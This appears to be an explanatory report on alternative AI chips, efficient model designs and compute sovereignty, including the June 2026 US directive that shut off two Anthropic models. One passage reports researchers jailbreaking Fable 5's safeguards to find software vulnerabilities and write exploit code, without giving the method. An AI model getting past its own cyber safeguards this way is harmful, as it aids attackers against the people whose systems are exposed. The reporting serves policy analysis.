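# Alternative AI chips and model designs as a hedge against dependence on hyperscale compute, and what they mean for safety

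## What is hyperscale compute, and what could replace it?

Hyperscale compute is computing capacity in very large data centres that a few cloud and AI companies own or lease. Developers train nearly all of the most advanced AI systems in these data centres and serve them to users around the world from there. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them. Most of the data centres are in the United States, with China a distant second. Governments elsewhere increasingly think they should reduce their dependence on this supply, and researchers and companies offer several ways to do it: other kinds of chip, model designs that need less computing, and methods for training one model across many sites. Advocates usually propose these as a hedge, a partial substitute kept ready in case the main supply is cut off, is restricted or becomes too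 expensive.

The same concentration matters for safety. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing gives governments an unusually effective way to govern AI. Large clusters are easy to detect, suppliers can withhold physical chips, anyone can measure a chip's capacity, and only a few firms make the chips. A hedge that works will weaken some of these properties, largely because it is meant to reduce dependence on large clusters and a few suppliers.

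### Why the machines are so large

A neural network does a very large amount of simple arithmetic. What it has learned is stored in its weights, which are numbers arranged in large tables called matrices. To process text, the computer turns each token (a word or fragment of one) into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. A matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns holds 100 million weights, and multiplying one list by it takes 100 million multiplications and about as many additions. Each of these is one floating-point operation (FLOP), so a model that uses all its weights needs roughly two FLOP per weight for every token. Most of the multiplications don't depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do many of them at the same time. The graphics processing unit (GPU), first built to draw images, is such a chip. It is now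 the dominant kind of accelerator, the general name for chips that do neural-network arithmetic quickly.

Training sets the weights. The computer runs a batch of text through the model, measures how far the predictions miss, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all of them slightly. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, and together they take around six FLOP per weight per token, over trillions of tokens. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a short-lived American export rule of January 2025 used 10^26 FLOP to mark out the most advanced models. A single chip doing 10^15 FLOP a second, about the 16-bit peak of Nvidia's H100, would need some 3,000 years to do that much computation. Ten thousand of them would need about four months, if none ever had to wait for another.

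During training, chips constantly wait for one another, because each handles a share of the data or a slice of the model and they must combine their results before the next step can begin. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, rates training as the hardest to move between sites of the AI workloads compared, because it needs such tight synchronisation. Developers therefore put the chips close together and join them with links far faster than an ordinary internet connection. They have also kept adding chips. *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports an estimate that larger numbers of chips account for 40% of the growth in training compute, with the rest coming from longer runs and better chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on an estimated 10,000 chips and later planned a cluster of 400,000 with Oracle.

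Inference runs the finished model to produce answers. One answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, and copies of a model can work in different buildings or countries without exchanging data. Inference speed is often limited by memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory per second, because the chip has to read the model's weights to write each new token. For example, a chip that reads four terabytes a second can read a model with 100 billion one-byte weights 40 times a second, so it can write at most 40 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic is. Operators partly get around this limit by using each read of the weights to serve many users. The limit is also why accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack and place right beside the processor.

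Most of OpenAI's compute goes to work other than final training runs. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A government that budgets only for one large training run has therefore left out much of the compute it needs to stay at the frontier.

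### From circuit design to cloud service

Designers of a new accelerator license some of its circuit blocks ready-made, as IP cores, and lay them out with specialised design software. The British firm Arm is the best-known licensor of processor designs, and the American firms Synopsys and Cadence lead in design software. Completing the blueprint for a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to IAPS. The big chip designers are the American firms Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, and the main Chinese one is Huawei.

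Most of these companies own no factory, so they send their designs to a foundry, which manufactures chips for other companies. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), nearly the entire world supply flows through TSMC, whose plants are mostly in Taiwan. The foundry needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes them. Packaging then joins the processor and its memory into one unit. Epoch AI notes that TSMC also controls essentially all the capacity for the advanced packaging method that leading AI chips use, while firms such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States do other assembly and testing. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. It is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and in late 2025 it was perhaps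 the tightest limit on production.

Networking equipment ties the finished chips into a cluster, and the American companies Nvidia and Broadcom are prominent suppliers. Software translates a model into instructions for a particular chip, and most AI developers have built on Nvidia's platform, CUDA. The data centre houses, powers and cools everything. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey, puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts by the end of 2025, about equal to New York State's peak demand. This layer is the most local, although Cruzes points out that grid connections and permits usually take much longer than installing the computers. The last layer is the cloud service, which rents out the machines. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google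 as the leading providers, followed by China's Alibaba and Tencent.

A country that builds its own data centre, fills it with Nvidia chips and runs its own cloud has taken over two of these nine layers. That has some value, but politicians tend to talk as if it covered all nine. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) similarly argues that keeping data inside the border can make a country look more autonomous than it is, because actual control also depends on who owns the hardware and who supplies it.

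### Who holds the world's AI computing

Analysts usually measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an Nvidia H100, then multiply by the number of chips. Stanford HAI put the world's stock at about 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and found that it had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is still doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

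Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies known as the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has around a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* Chip design is similarly concentrated, with Nvidia's chips supplying over 66% of the capacity in use.

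The companies that use hyperscale compute often don't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. These are median estimates with wide error bars.

Three figures circulate for China's share, each measuring something different. Epoch AI's May 2025 figure of 15% counted large GPU clusters. The 10% above counts chips by the country where they end up. Chinese companies own just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That count excludes smuggled chips, which would add three or four percentage points on Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts 90% of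 the computing for frontier AI in the United States and China combined. The older cluster count also gives 90%, while the newer count gives 82%, a difference that hardly changes the picture for other countries.

Two common measures are more misleading. The first is the number of data centres. Germany has 529 and China has 449, but Germany is not thought to have more AI computing. The second is the H100-equivalent, which reflects peak arithmetic but not memory. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6 times. The shares above are therefore a fair guide to who can train large models, but a rougher guide to who can serve them.

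### Four families of alternative

The proposals for reducing this dependence fall into four groups.

- Digital accelerators other than the GPU do the same matrix arithmetic with circuits more narrowly specialised for it; Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which supplies about three quarters of Google's own compute, is the biggest success so far.
- Some chips compute with analog signals, light or spikes: they do arithmetic with electrical currents inside the memory that holds the weights, or with beams of light, or with brief pulses modelled on those of the brain.
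- Model designs that need less computing leave the chip alone and reduce the operations, or the memory traffic, behind each token.
- Decentralised training joins machines at many sites over ordinary network links, and a related approach makes do with older hardware. Stanford HAI counts 69 notable models trained on Nvidia's V100, a 2017 design, against 28 on the H100.

These alternatives work on different layers of the supply chain, so they protect against different risks. The TPU protects Google from Nvidia's prices but not from a blockade of Taiwan, because TSMC makes both the TPU and Nvidia's chips. A more efficient model design helps in almost any shortage, but it helps owners of giant and small clusters alike, so it may leave the gap between them unchanged.

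### What the hedge is for

A hedge can be slower and more expensive than the main supply in normal times and still be worth its cost if it works when the main supply fails. Its value therefore depends on which failure a government has in mind, and official documents are often vague about this. The foreword to the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), for example, groups together "resilience, access and long-term economic security". Such language covers at least three separate aims: access to inference, the ability to train frontier models, and control over the supply chain.

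All three are forms of compute sovereignty, a state's ability to obtain and use the computing it needs without another party being able to stop it. Most writers treat this as a matter of degree. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a range from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) offers a formula for AI sovereignty as a whole. It scores a country from 0 to 1 on data, compute, models and norms, then adds the scores with weights that reflect the country's priorities. The compute score is 1 − e^(−ax), where x is spending and a is how well the country turns money into capacity, so the first dollars add the most. Reliance on foreigners is a separate penalty that rises linearly with openness. That linear assumption, made for simplicity, seems to be the weak point here, because reliance on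 a supplier does no harm until the supplier cuts the country off, and then the country can lose everything that depended on it.

Access to inference is the most attainable of the three aims. Woodward and Rogoyski think states that could never train a frontier model could still control their own access. They could do this with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. The hardware needed is no longer trivial. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s, and serving a whole country would take many times more. A mid-sized state can still afford that. Running its own copy protects a state against the sudden loss of a foreign service, such as Anthropic's customers suffered in June 2026 when a US export directive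 led the company to switch off two models worldwide. It does not guarantee access to newer models, because somebody else has to keep training and publishing them, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future Chinese releases.

Training frontier models requires compute and spending on a much larger scale. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers that Epoch AI tracks, had access to about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. According to CNAS (2026), the five hyperscalers plan almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, most of it for AI infrastructure. The cost of staying at the frontier also grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, according to figures used by Woodward and Rogoyski. Several countries train useful models of their own for far less, but such models will not be at the frontier.

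Controlling the supply chain is even harder. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, judges that no state outside the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to every layer, whatever it spends. Even the United States relies on Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and Korean memory. But a cutoff in chip supply takes effect slowly. A foreign government can shut off a cloud service overnight, while installed chips keep working after the supplier stops selling. Epoch AI found that developers were still publishing frontier models trained on a leading chip a median of 3.9 years after its release. A country cut off from new chips would have roughly that long to find another source, though by then, at the present pace of growth, the rest of the world would be adding more than thirty times as much computing each quarter as it does now.

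## Why do governments want a hedge?

Governments had worried about suddenly losing a foreign AI service but had not experienced it until June 2026, when the US government caused such a loss. Many politicians in Europe and Britain concluded from this that they needed a fallback of their own. The case supports some kinds of hedge much better than others.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, and classifiers (smaller AI systems that check each exchange) blocked requests that might help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software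 vulnerabilities despite the safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted senior American officials, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell one company that particular exports need a licence, without publishing a rule for everyone. Anthropic now needed a licence before letting any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, use either model anywhere in the world. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, announced that it was disabling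 both models for all customers. Customers on the big cloud platforms also lost access, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, because the legal duty fell on the model's supplier, not the platform.

According to Reuters, Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but the order covered every destination, including allies. Anthropic replied that the government had shown it only a narrow jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards for one kind of request. Anthropic later found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

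The order also stretched the law. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that it was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips that train it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it didn't yet have that power. One customer with employees in Canada sued. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises a question that was still unsettled.

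On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored that model to some American organisations. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. When the controls ended, the company was still negotiating with the government over access for Mythos 5's foreign partners.

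### How Europe and Britain reacted

*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collected the first responses. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the country's AI capability was now the central question for national security. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised British regulators for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. The European Commission urgently assessed the consequences, and Anthropic's chief executive attended a working lunch with G7 leaders, according to Tech Policy Press' *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*.

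Much of the policy was already in place, though. The Commission had published its package on technological sovereignty on 3 June, nine days before the letter. *24 Months*, an essay Kendall wrote as British technology secretary, doesn't mention the directive. Kendall argued that a country has handed part of its defence to others if it can't run, test and protect advanced AI for itself. But Kendall gave at least as much room to economic motives, writing that foreigners made the money from things Britain invented in earlier technology waves, and that ministers now struggle to regulate social media companies because none of the major ones is British. According to Daws (2026), in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*, the council, which advises the British government, warned in October that the country risked becoming a high-value AI customer. Governments tend to fund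 a hedge against a cutoff from the same budget as a plan to build a national industry, and to defend both in the same speeches, although they are different projects.

### What the case says about chips

The directive showed that one government can cut off worldwide access to a model in an evening, without publishing criteria or exempting its allies. The loss was fairly small because Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models kept running, so most users only had to use the next best model for nearly three weeks. A longer or broader cutoff would do much more damage, and people disagree about how likely one is.

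Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have seen it work, so June may not have been an aberration, even if commercial pressure corrected it within weeks. Events that month support them, since the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) cites an older case from ordinary software, when Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order. The council still thinks a large or lasting cutoff of office software and cloud hosting is unlikely.

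Domestic chips alone would not have helped anyone in June. Even with 100,000 French accelerators, France could not have run Fable 5, because Anthropic held the weights. France would have needed the weights of another good model, which it could have run on the Nvidia chips it already had. The French AI and Digital Council similarly argues that hosting computers on French soil might give Paris some leverage in negotiations but would not stop Washington from switching off an American service.

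Earlier American export rules, especially the one issued in January 2025, give governments a better reason to spend on their own chips than the events of June 2026. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China from October 2022 and later extended the controls to other places from which chips might reach China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under arms embargoes got almost none, and everyone else, including some allies, faced caps on the computing power they could import. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, but Woodward and Rogoyski note that the legal authority behind it remains.

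The threat may also be moving away from chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. It suggests that the United States and its partners add other controls, including on access to running models. If Washington takes that advice, other countries will face more episodes like June's, and a hardware-only hedge will cover less of the risk.

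### Why a latecomer might bet on a new kind of chip

A country that buys the leaders' chips usually stays dependent on the leaders. CNAS's Sovereign AI Index, published in April 2026, compares national programmes. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, about 70% of the projects it tracks involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for more than two-thirds of the disclosed investment. All fifty top-ranked models come from the United States or China. CNAS concludes that national data centres built to escape American cloud companies mostly move the dependence to another layer of American technology. Such a country can't expect to win on price either. Industrial electricity costs about twice as much in Europe as in the United States, so the same chip is more expensive to run in Europe.

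The argument for unconventional hardware is that it might weaken Nvidia's lead, which rests on years of refining one type of chip and the software around it. If a device that computed with light or analog signals did the same job far better, some of that work would lose its value, and a country with strong physics laboratories could compete from a nearly equal position. ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research, makes a version of this case in *Nature Computes Better*. It argues that AI is now the main economic driver of demand for computing power and relies mostly on a few well-known mathematical operations, so a newcomer only has to build something that does those operations much more cheaply, not a complete general-purpose computer. ARIA concedes that problems of scale, manufacturing and cost have kept earlier new kinds of computer out of the market. It considers hardware riskier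 than algorithms but more likely to change the industry, because so many people are already working on algorithms.

The UK government has adopted a moderate form of the argument. It wants "strategic leverage" in a few areas, such as photonics and chips that run models on local devices, and does not plan to copy the whole supply chain. *The UK at the AI frontier*, from the British innovation agency Digital Catapult, applies the same reasoning to models. It suggests that a shift to smaller, specialised designs could let the UK compete, since scaling alone shows signs of diminishing returns. That premise is shaky because, as Woodward and Rogoyski observe, recent forecasts of a plateau have repeatedly proved premature. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor whom Nolan interviewed, gives a stronger reason for building small models: if a cheaper model is only a few percentage points worse, closing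 the gap may not be worth the cost.

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, examined the alternatives more broadly in April 2026. *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026) reports that CETaS researchers assessed 15 emerging approaches, covering model designs, training methods and hardware. They warned that the dominance of current methods can hide the promise of newer ones, because engineers have spent so long optimising existing systems. This is a fair reason for a government to pay for testing before the market will, and CETaS recommends shared hardware testbeds. But it also expects progress to come from combining approaches rather than from a single breakthrough, and it expects access to large-scale computing to keep separating strong nations from weak ones. Both would put countries that start late at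 a disadvantage. If a new chip works, the hyperscalers can buy it in far larger numbers than the country that invented it. CETaS adds that automating AI research could let people pursue many more approaches at once, which would presumably help most where the most AI is already running.

A country also has to keep what it invents. Kendall offers a British precedent. In the 1970s the government backed Inmos, a risky chip start-up, and some of its former staff helped build Arm, whose designs are now in 99% of smartphones. Kendall also credits Inmos with leading to Graphcore, a Bristol company that designed an unusual AI chip. The precedent supports the claim that a latecomer can lead in a new kind of chip, but SoftBank of Japan bought Arm in 2016 and Graphcore in 2024, which shows how easily that lead can pass to foreign owners.

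Time is also short. Kendall gives Britain 24 months, and designing even a conventional AI chip takes a year or longer, before anyone manufactures it or writes software for it. Military buyers might be more patient with new designs. The Chatham House research paper *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) suggests that defence-driven innovation may soon challenge the view that only the United States and China can compete. The latecomer argument is a reasonable case for funding research but a weaker one for treating that research as insurance, since it provides a hedge only if it succeeds.

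### Cheaper and faster hedges

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a layered strategy, and none of the layers is a new kind of chip. Negotiated access would be the cheapest. They want producer states to promise published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and remedies, much as governments already arrange for energy and defence supplies. They judge Britain's remaining exposure to be mainly diplomatic, because no amount of British hardware guarantees access to American frontier models. However, such promises require political concessions. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. A producer state can also break its promise, and in June the first organisations to get an exemption were American.

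Open-weight models deal with June's problem directly. CEPA, a Washington think tank on European affairs, points out that no country can suddenly ban their use. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the machines to run one for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Open-weight models are good, but clearly weaker than the best closed models in some areas. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers might find the gap smaller.

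This hedge has its own political risks. In the same month, reports that Washington might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models drew protests from two groups, one representing 179 founders and companies and the other including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights and own enough machines to run them, instead of relying on a copy hosted by someone else. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on groups of at least 64 accelerators. Alternative chips could be useful for running models sooner than for training them. A cheaper inference chip from another supplier would reduce the cost of running the stored model and make it easier to keep in use if chip sales stopped.

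Pooling computing with other countries would help with scale. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed after the shutdown that the EU share computing with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Even the EU's planned "gigafactories" would hold only about 100,000 processors each, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 already has some 550,000 accelerators. But the partners would still import their chips from the same supplier, and they would have to decide who goes first when there isn't enough computing for everyone.

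The last rival strategy is to specialise in one link of the supply chain that others can't do without. The Netherlands has the strongest position of this kind through ASML, and Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that states use such strengths to bargain for guaranteed access. This leverage provides no computing in an emergency, but it helps deter others from causing one. The owner of a chokepoint isn't always free to decide how to use it, though. The Dutch government restricted ASML's sales to China in 2023 under American pressure. A successful photonic chip would give Britain similar leverage, but that leverage would shrink over time if Chatham House is right that people eventually get around any single point of control.

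### The Galileo precedent

Europe has built a hedge against American technology before. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski write that this possibility was enough to make Europe build Galileo, Russia revive GLONASS and China build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. They call the parallel with frontier AI close, because when one state controls a capability that everyone needs, even its allies build their own. They think assurances are harder to believe for AI, because private companies own the models and answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

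The motive is similar, and stronger now that Washington has actually cut off its allies' access to an AI model. But satellite navigation is a much weaker guide to whether governments can afford a copy of frontier AI. Its goal is fairly stable. Once a constellation can place a phone within a few metres, its owner mainly has to maintain and gradually improve it. The cost of staying at the AI frontier, by contrast, more than doubles each year. EU governments approved Galileo in 2002 and it began its first services in 2016. A 14-year delay would leave an AI programme too far behind to catch up.

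One navigation constellation can also serve every receiver in range, and a phone can combine Galileo with GPS to get a better position than either gives alone. But AI inference uses computing for every answer, so a national system that works well for one ministry may be far too small for a whole economy. Even Galileo has depended on foreign rockets. Russia launched many of its satellites, and after that cooperation ended over the invasion of Ukraine, Europe launched four more in 2024 on rockets from SpaceX, an American company.

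Hedging is easier with AI than with satellite navigation. Moonshot publishes the weights of a model not far behind the best, whereas nobody offered Europe a free copy of GPS to run itself. A government can have a useful fallback within months for a small fraction of what Galileo cost, although a stored model, unlike a navigation signal, will fall behind with each new release.

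## How far can other digital chips replace the GPU?

Other digital chips can already run many models, and run some of them much faster than a GPU, but very few have trained a frontier model. During inference, a GPU's arithmetic units often sit idle while they wait for data, so a chip with a better memory design can compete without matching Nvidia's arithmetic speed. Training keeps those units busy, so Nvidia's speed matters much more there.

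### Why memory limits inference

A chip answers a prompt in two phases. During prefill it processes the whole prompt at once, so it can read each weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens. During decode it writes the answer, rereading the weights for each token. Prefill is therefore often limited by arithmetic and decode by memory, as Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. For one user's stream, the limit on decode is a simple division:

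most tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) expresses the same limit as a minimum time per token, and counts the cache as well as the weights in the bytes the chip must read. The cache stores intermediate results for the text so far, so the chip doesn't have to recompute them, and it grows with the conversation. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights, the cache takes about 131 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, so a text of 100,000 tokens adds 13 GB to the 16 GB of weights. Operators can beat the limit with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, but the gain depends on how often the drafts are right.

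Faster arithmetic hardly speeds up decode. Decode needs only one or two operations for each byte the chip reads, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), while a modern accelerator could do hundreds in the time it takes to read that byte. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) simulated an accelerator at clock speeds from 200 to 1,400 megahertz and found that a faster clock brought little or no gain in decode once memory was the limit. More memory bandwidth helped, with diminishing returns.

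GPU makers have improved arithmetic speed more than memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson calculate that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. They wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for running language models. HBM, the usual way to increase bandwidth, became about 35% more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025. Ordinary memory had been getting cheaper until the prices of all kinds of memory jumped in 2026. So a newcomer can try to supply more bandwidth than HBM does, or accept less bandwidth and use cheaper parts.

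### Axelera's Europa

The Dutch company Axelera AI chose the cheaper approach for Europa, which it began shipping in September 2026. Europa uses digital in-memory computing. XPU.pub's *Axelera Europa chip* describes how the designers interleave the circuits that multiply and add with cells of SRAM, the fast memory on the processor chip itself. Data travels only a very short distance, so the chip uses less energy moving it. According to Peddie's *Europe builds its own AI server* (2026), Europa can do 629 trillion 8-bit operations a second within a 45-watt power budget.

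SRAM takes up a lot of space, so Europa's shared on-chip cache holds only 128 megabytes. A model with 32 billion weights, the largest Europa supports, takes up 32 GB at one byte per weight, or 250 times as much. The weights have to stay in LPDDR5, a low-power memory common in phones and laptops, which Europa reads at 200 GB/s. If the model is dense, meaning that it uses all its weights for every token, Europa can generate at most about 6 tokens a second (200 ÷ 32). At that speed the chip uses less than a thousandth of its arithmetic capacity. Axelera also sells a card with four Europa chips and a combined bandwidth of 800 GB/s, which raises the limit to 25 tokens a second if the chips share the work perfectly.

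Six tokens a second is roughly as fast as people read, which would be enough for a simple chatbot but is very slow for models that write a long chain of thought before they answer. A model that needs 5,000 tokens of reasoning would keep its user waiting 13 minutes on one chip and over three minutes on the card. Prefill, when the model processes its input, is much faster because it can use the chip's arithmetic capacity. At peak speed, a single Europa could process a 10,000-token document in about a second, but it would then need 27 minutes to write one of the same length.

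The chip still has a memory bottleneck when it runs a large language model for one person, although Axelera (2025) said in announcing it that the design "eliminates memory bottlenecks". That claim may be fair for image-recognition models, many of which are small enough to stay on the chip.

Nvidia's current Rubin GPU carries eight stacks of HBM4, and Ma and Patterson list the standard speed of each as 2,048 GB/s. The total of about 16 terabytes a second is enough for some 500 tokens a second on the same model, about 80 times the maximum for one Europa. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight would double the maximum token rate on either chip, usually with some loss of quality.

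Batching also narrows the gap, by serving many users with each read of the weights. Suppose 30 people use the model at the same time, each conversation is 4,000 tokens long, and the cache takes a quarter of a megabyte per token. The 30 caches then need about 30 GB, which just fits beside the weights in Europa's maximum of 64 GB. The chip reads 62 GB per step and manages about three steps a second, so it writes nearly 100 tokens a second in total, but only about three for each user. Europa can do the arithmetic for about 1,500 users per step, but at this conversation length its memory has room for only about 30.

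Batching also explains the speed advertised on Axelera's product page, which is up to 4,205 tokens a second for the four-chip card on Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. With 8-bit weights, a single stream could reach only about 100 tokens a second, so the figure must be a total over many users. The same page lists the card with 32 or 64 GB of memory, while Peddie gives a maximum of 256 GB. The difference matters to a buyer because a model with 32 billion 8-bit weights would fill the 32 GB version and leave no room for a cache.

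Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small routing network picks a few blocks of weights, called experts, for each token and the rest go unused. If a model with 32 billion weights uses 3 billion at a time, the chip reads 3 GB per token, and the ceiling on one Europa rises to about 67 tokens a second. The chip must still hold all 32 GB. Batching also saves less, because different users' tokens use different experts and the chip may have to read most of the weights. Ma and Patterson count this design among the trends that make inference harder, because it needs more memory and more traffic between chips. On balance, it still suits a chip like Europa, which has a lot of memory relative to its bandwidth.

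Axelera gives up speed for the individual user to get a chip that draws little power and needs no scarce HBM. In *Europa AIPU*, Axelera claims the chip delivers three to five times the performance per dollar of competing products, citing internal tests and competitors' published data. Peddie found no public price for Europa, so buyers can't yet check the claim. A successor for data-centre racks, Titania, is due to enter production in the third quarter of 2027.

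### Memory stacked on logic

Fractile, a London company, wants much more bandwidth than HBM offers. In a GPU package, all the data from the HBM has to cross the processor's edges. Fractile instead puts the memory directly above the processing circuits, so vertical connections can be spread over the whole area of the chip. This allows many more connections and makes each one shorter. The memory is DRAM, the dense kind used as main memory in computers, so a stack can hold much more than the same area of SRAM.

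The company's founder, Walter Goodwin, says this could make inference up to ten times faster, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *London's Fractile raises $720M for memory-first AI chips and hits $7B valuation*. Nobody has measured this on a production chip, and Fractile plans its first commercial product for 2027. Investors, including a UK government fund, valued the company at about $7 billion in November 2026. Evertiq's *UK chip startup Fractile raises $720 million in Series C* (2026) repeats the company's claim that the design will also have enough capacity for the world's largest models and long texts. If that is true, it would avoid the usual tradeoff between speed and capacity.

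Two independent engineers, Ma and Patterson, recommend stacking memory and logic as one of four research directions for inference. They estimate that placing the two close together on separate dies gives two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt. They prefer this to putting processors inside the memory die, which would require programmers to split a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to communicate. With separate dies, the pieces can be about a thousand times larger.

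The main problem with stacking is heat, because a stack has less surface through which to lose it than the same parts laid side by side. Designers can reduce the heat by running the logic slowly at a low voltage. This is fast enough for decode, which needs little arithmetic, but it makes the chip less suitable for prefill and training. Ma and Patterson also think the industry may need a standard connection between memory and logic. Without one, designers depend on custom memory, which few companies can manufacture.

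Harold (2026) reports in *Europe's AI chip moment* that Fractile's earlier work explored analog computing inside the memory, but its present design apparently does its arithmetic digitally. One competitor, the American company d-Matrix, has put stacked DRAM beneath the logic of its second-generation chip, Raptor, as Knight (2026) describes in *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits*.

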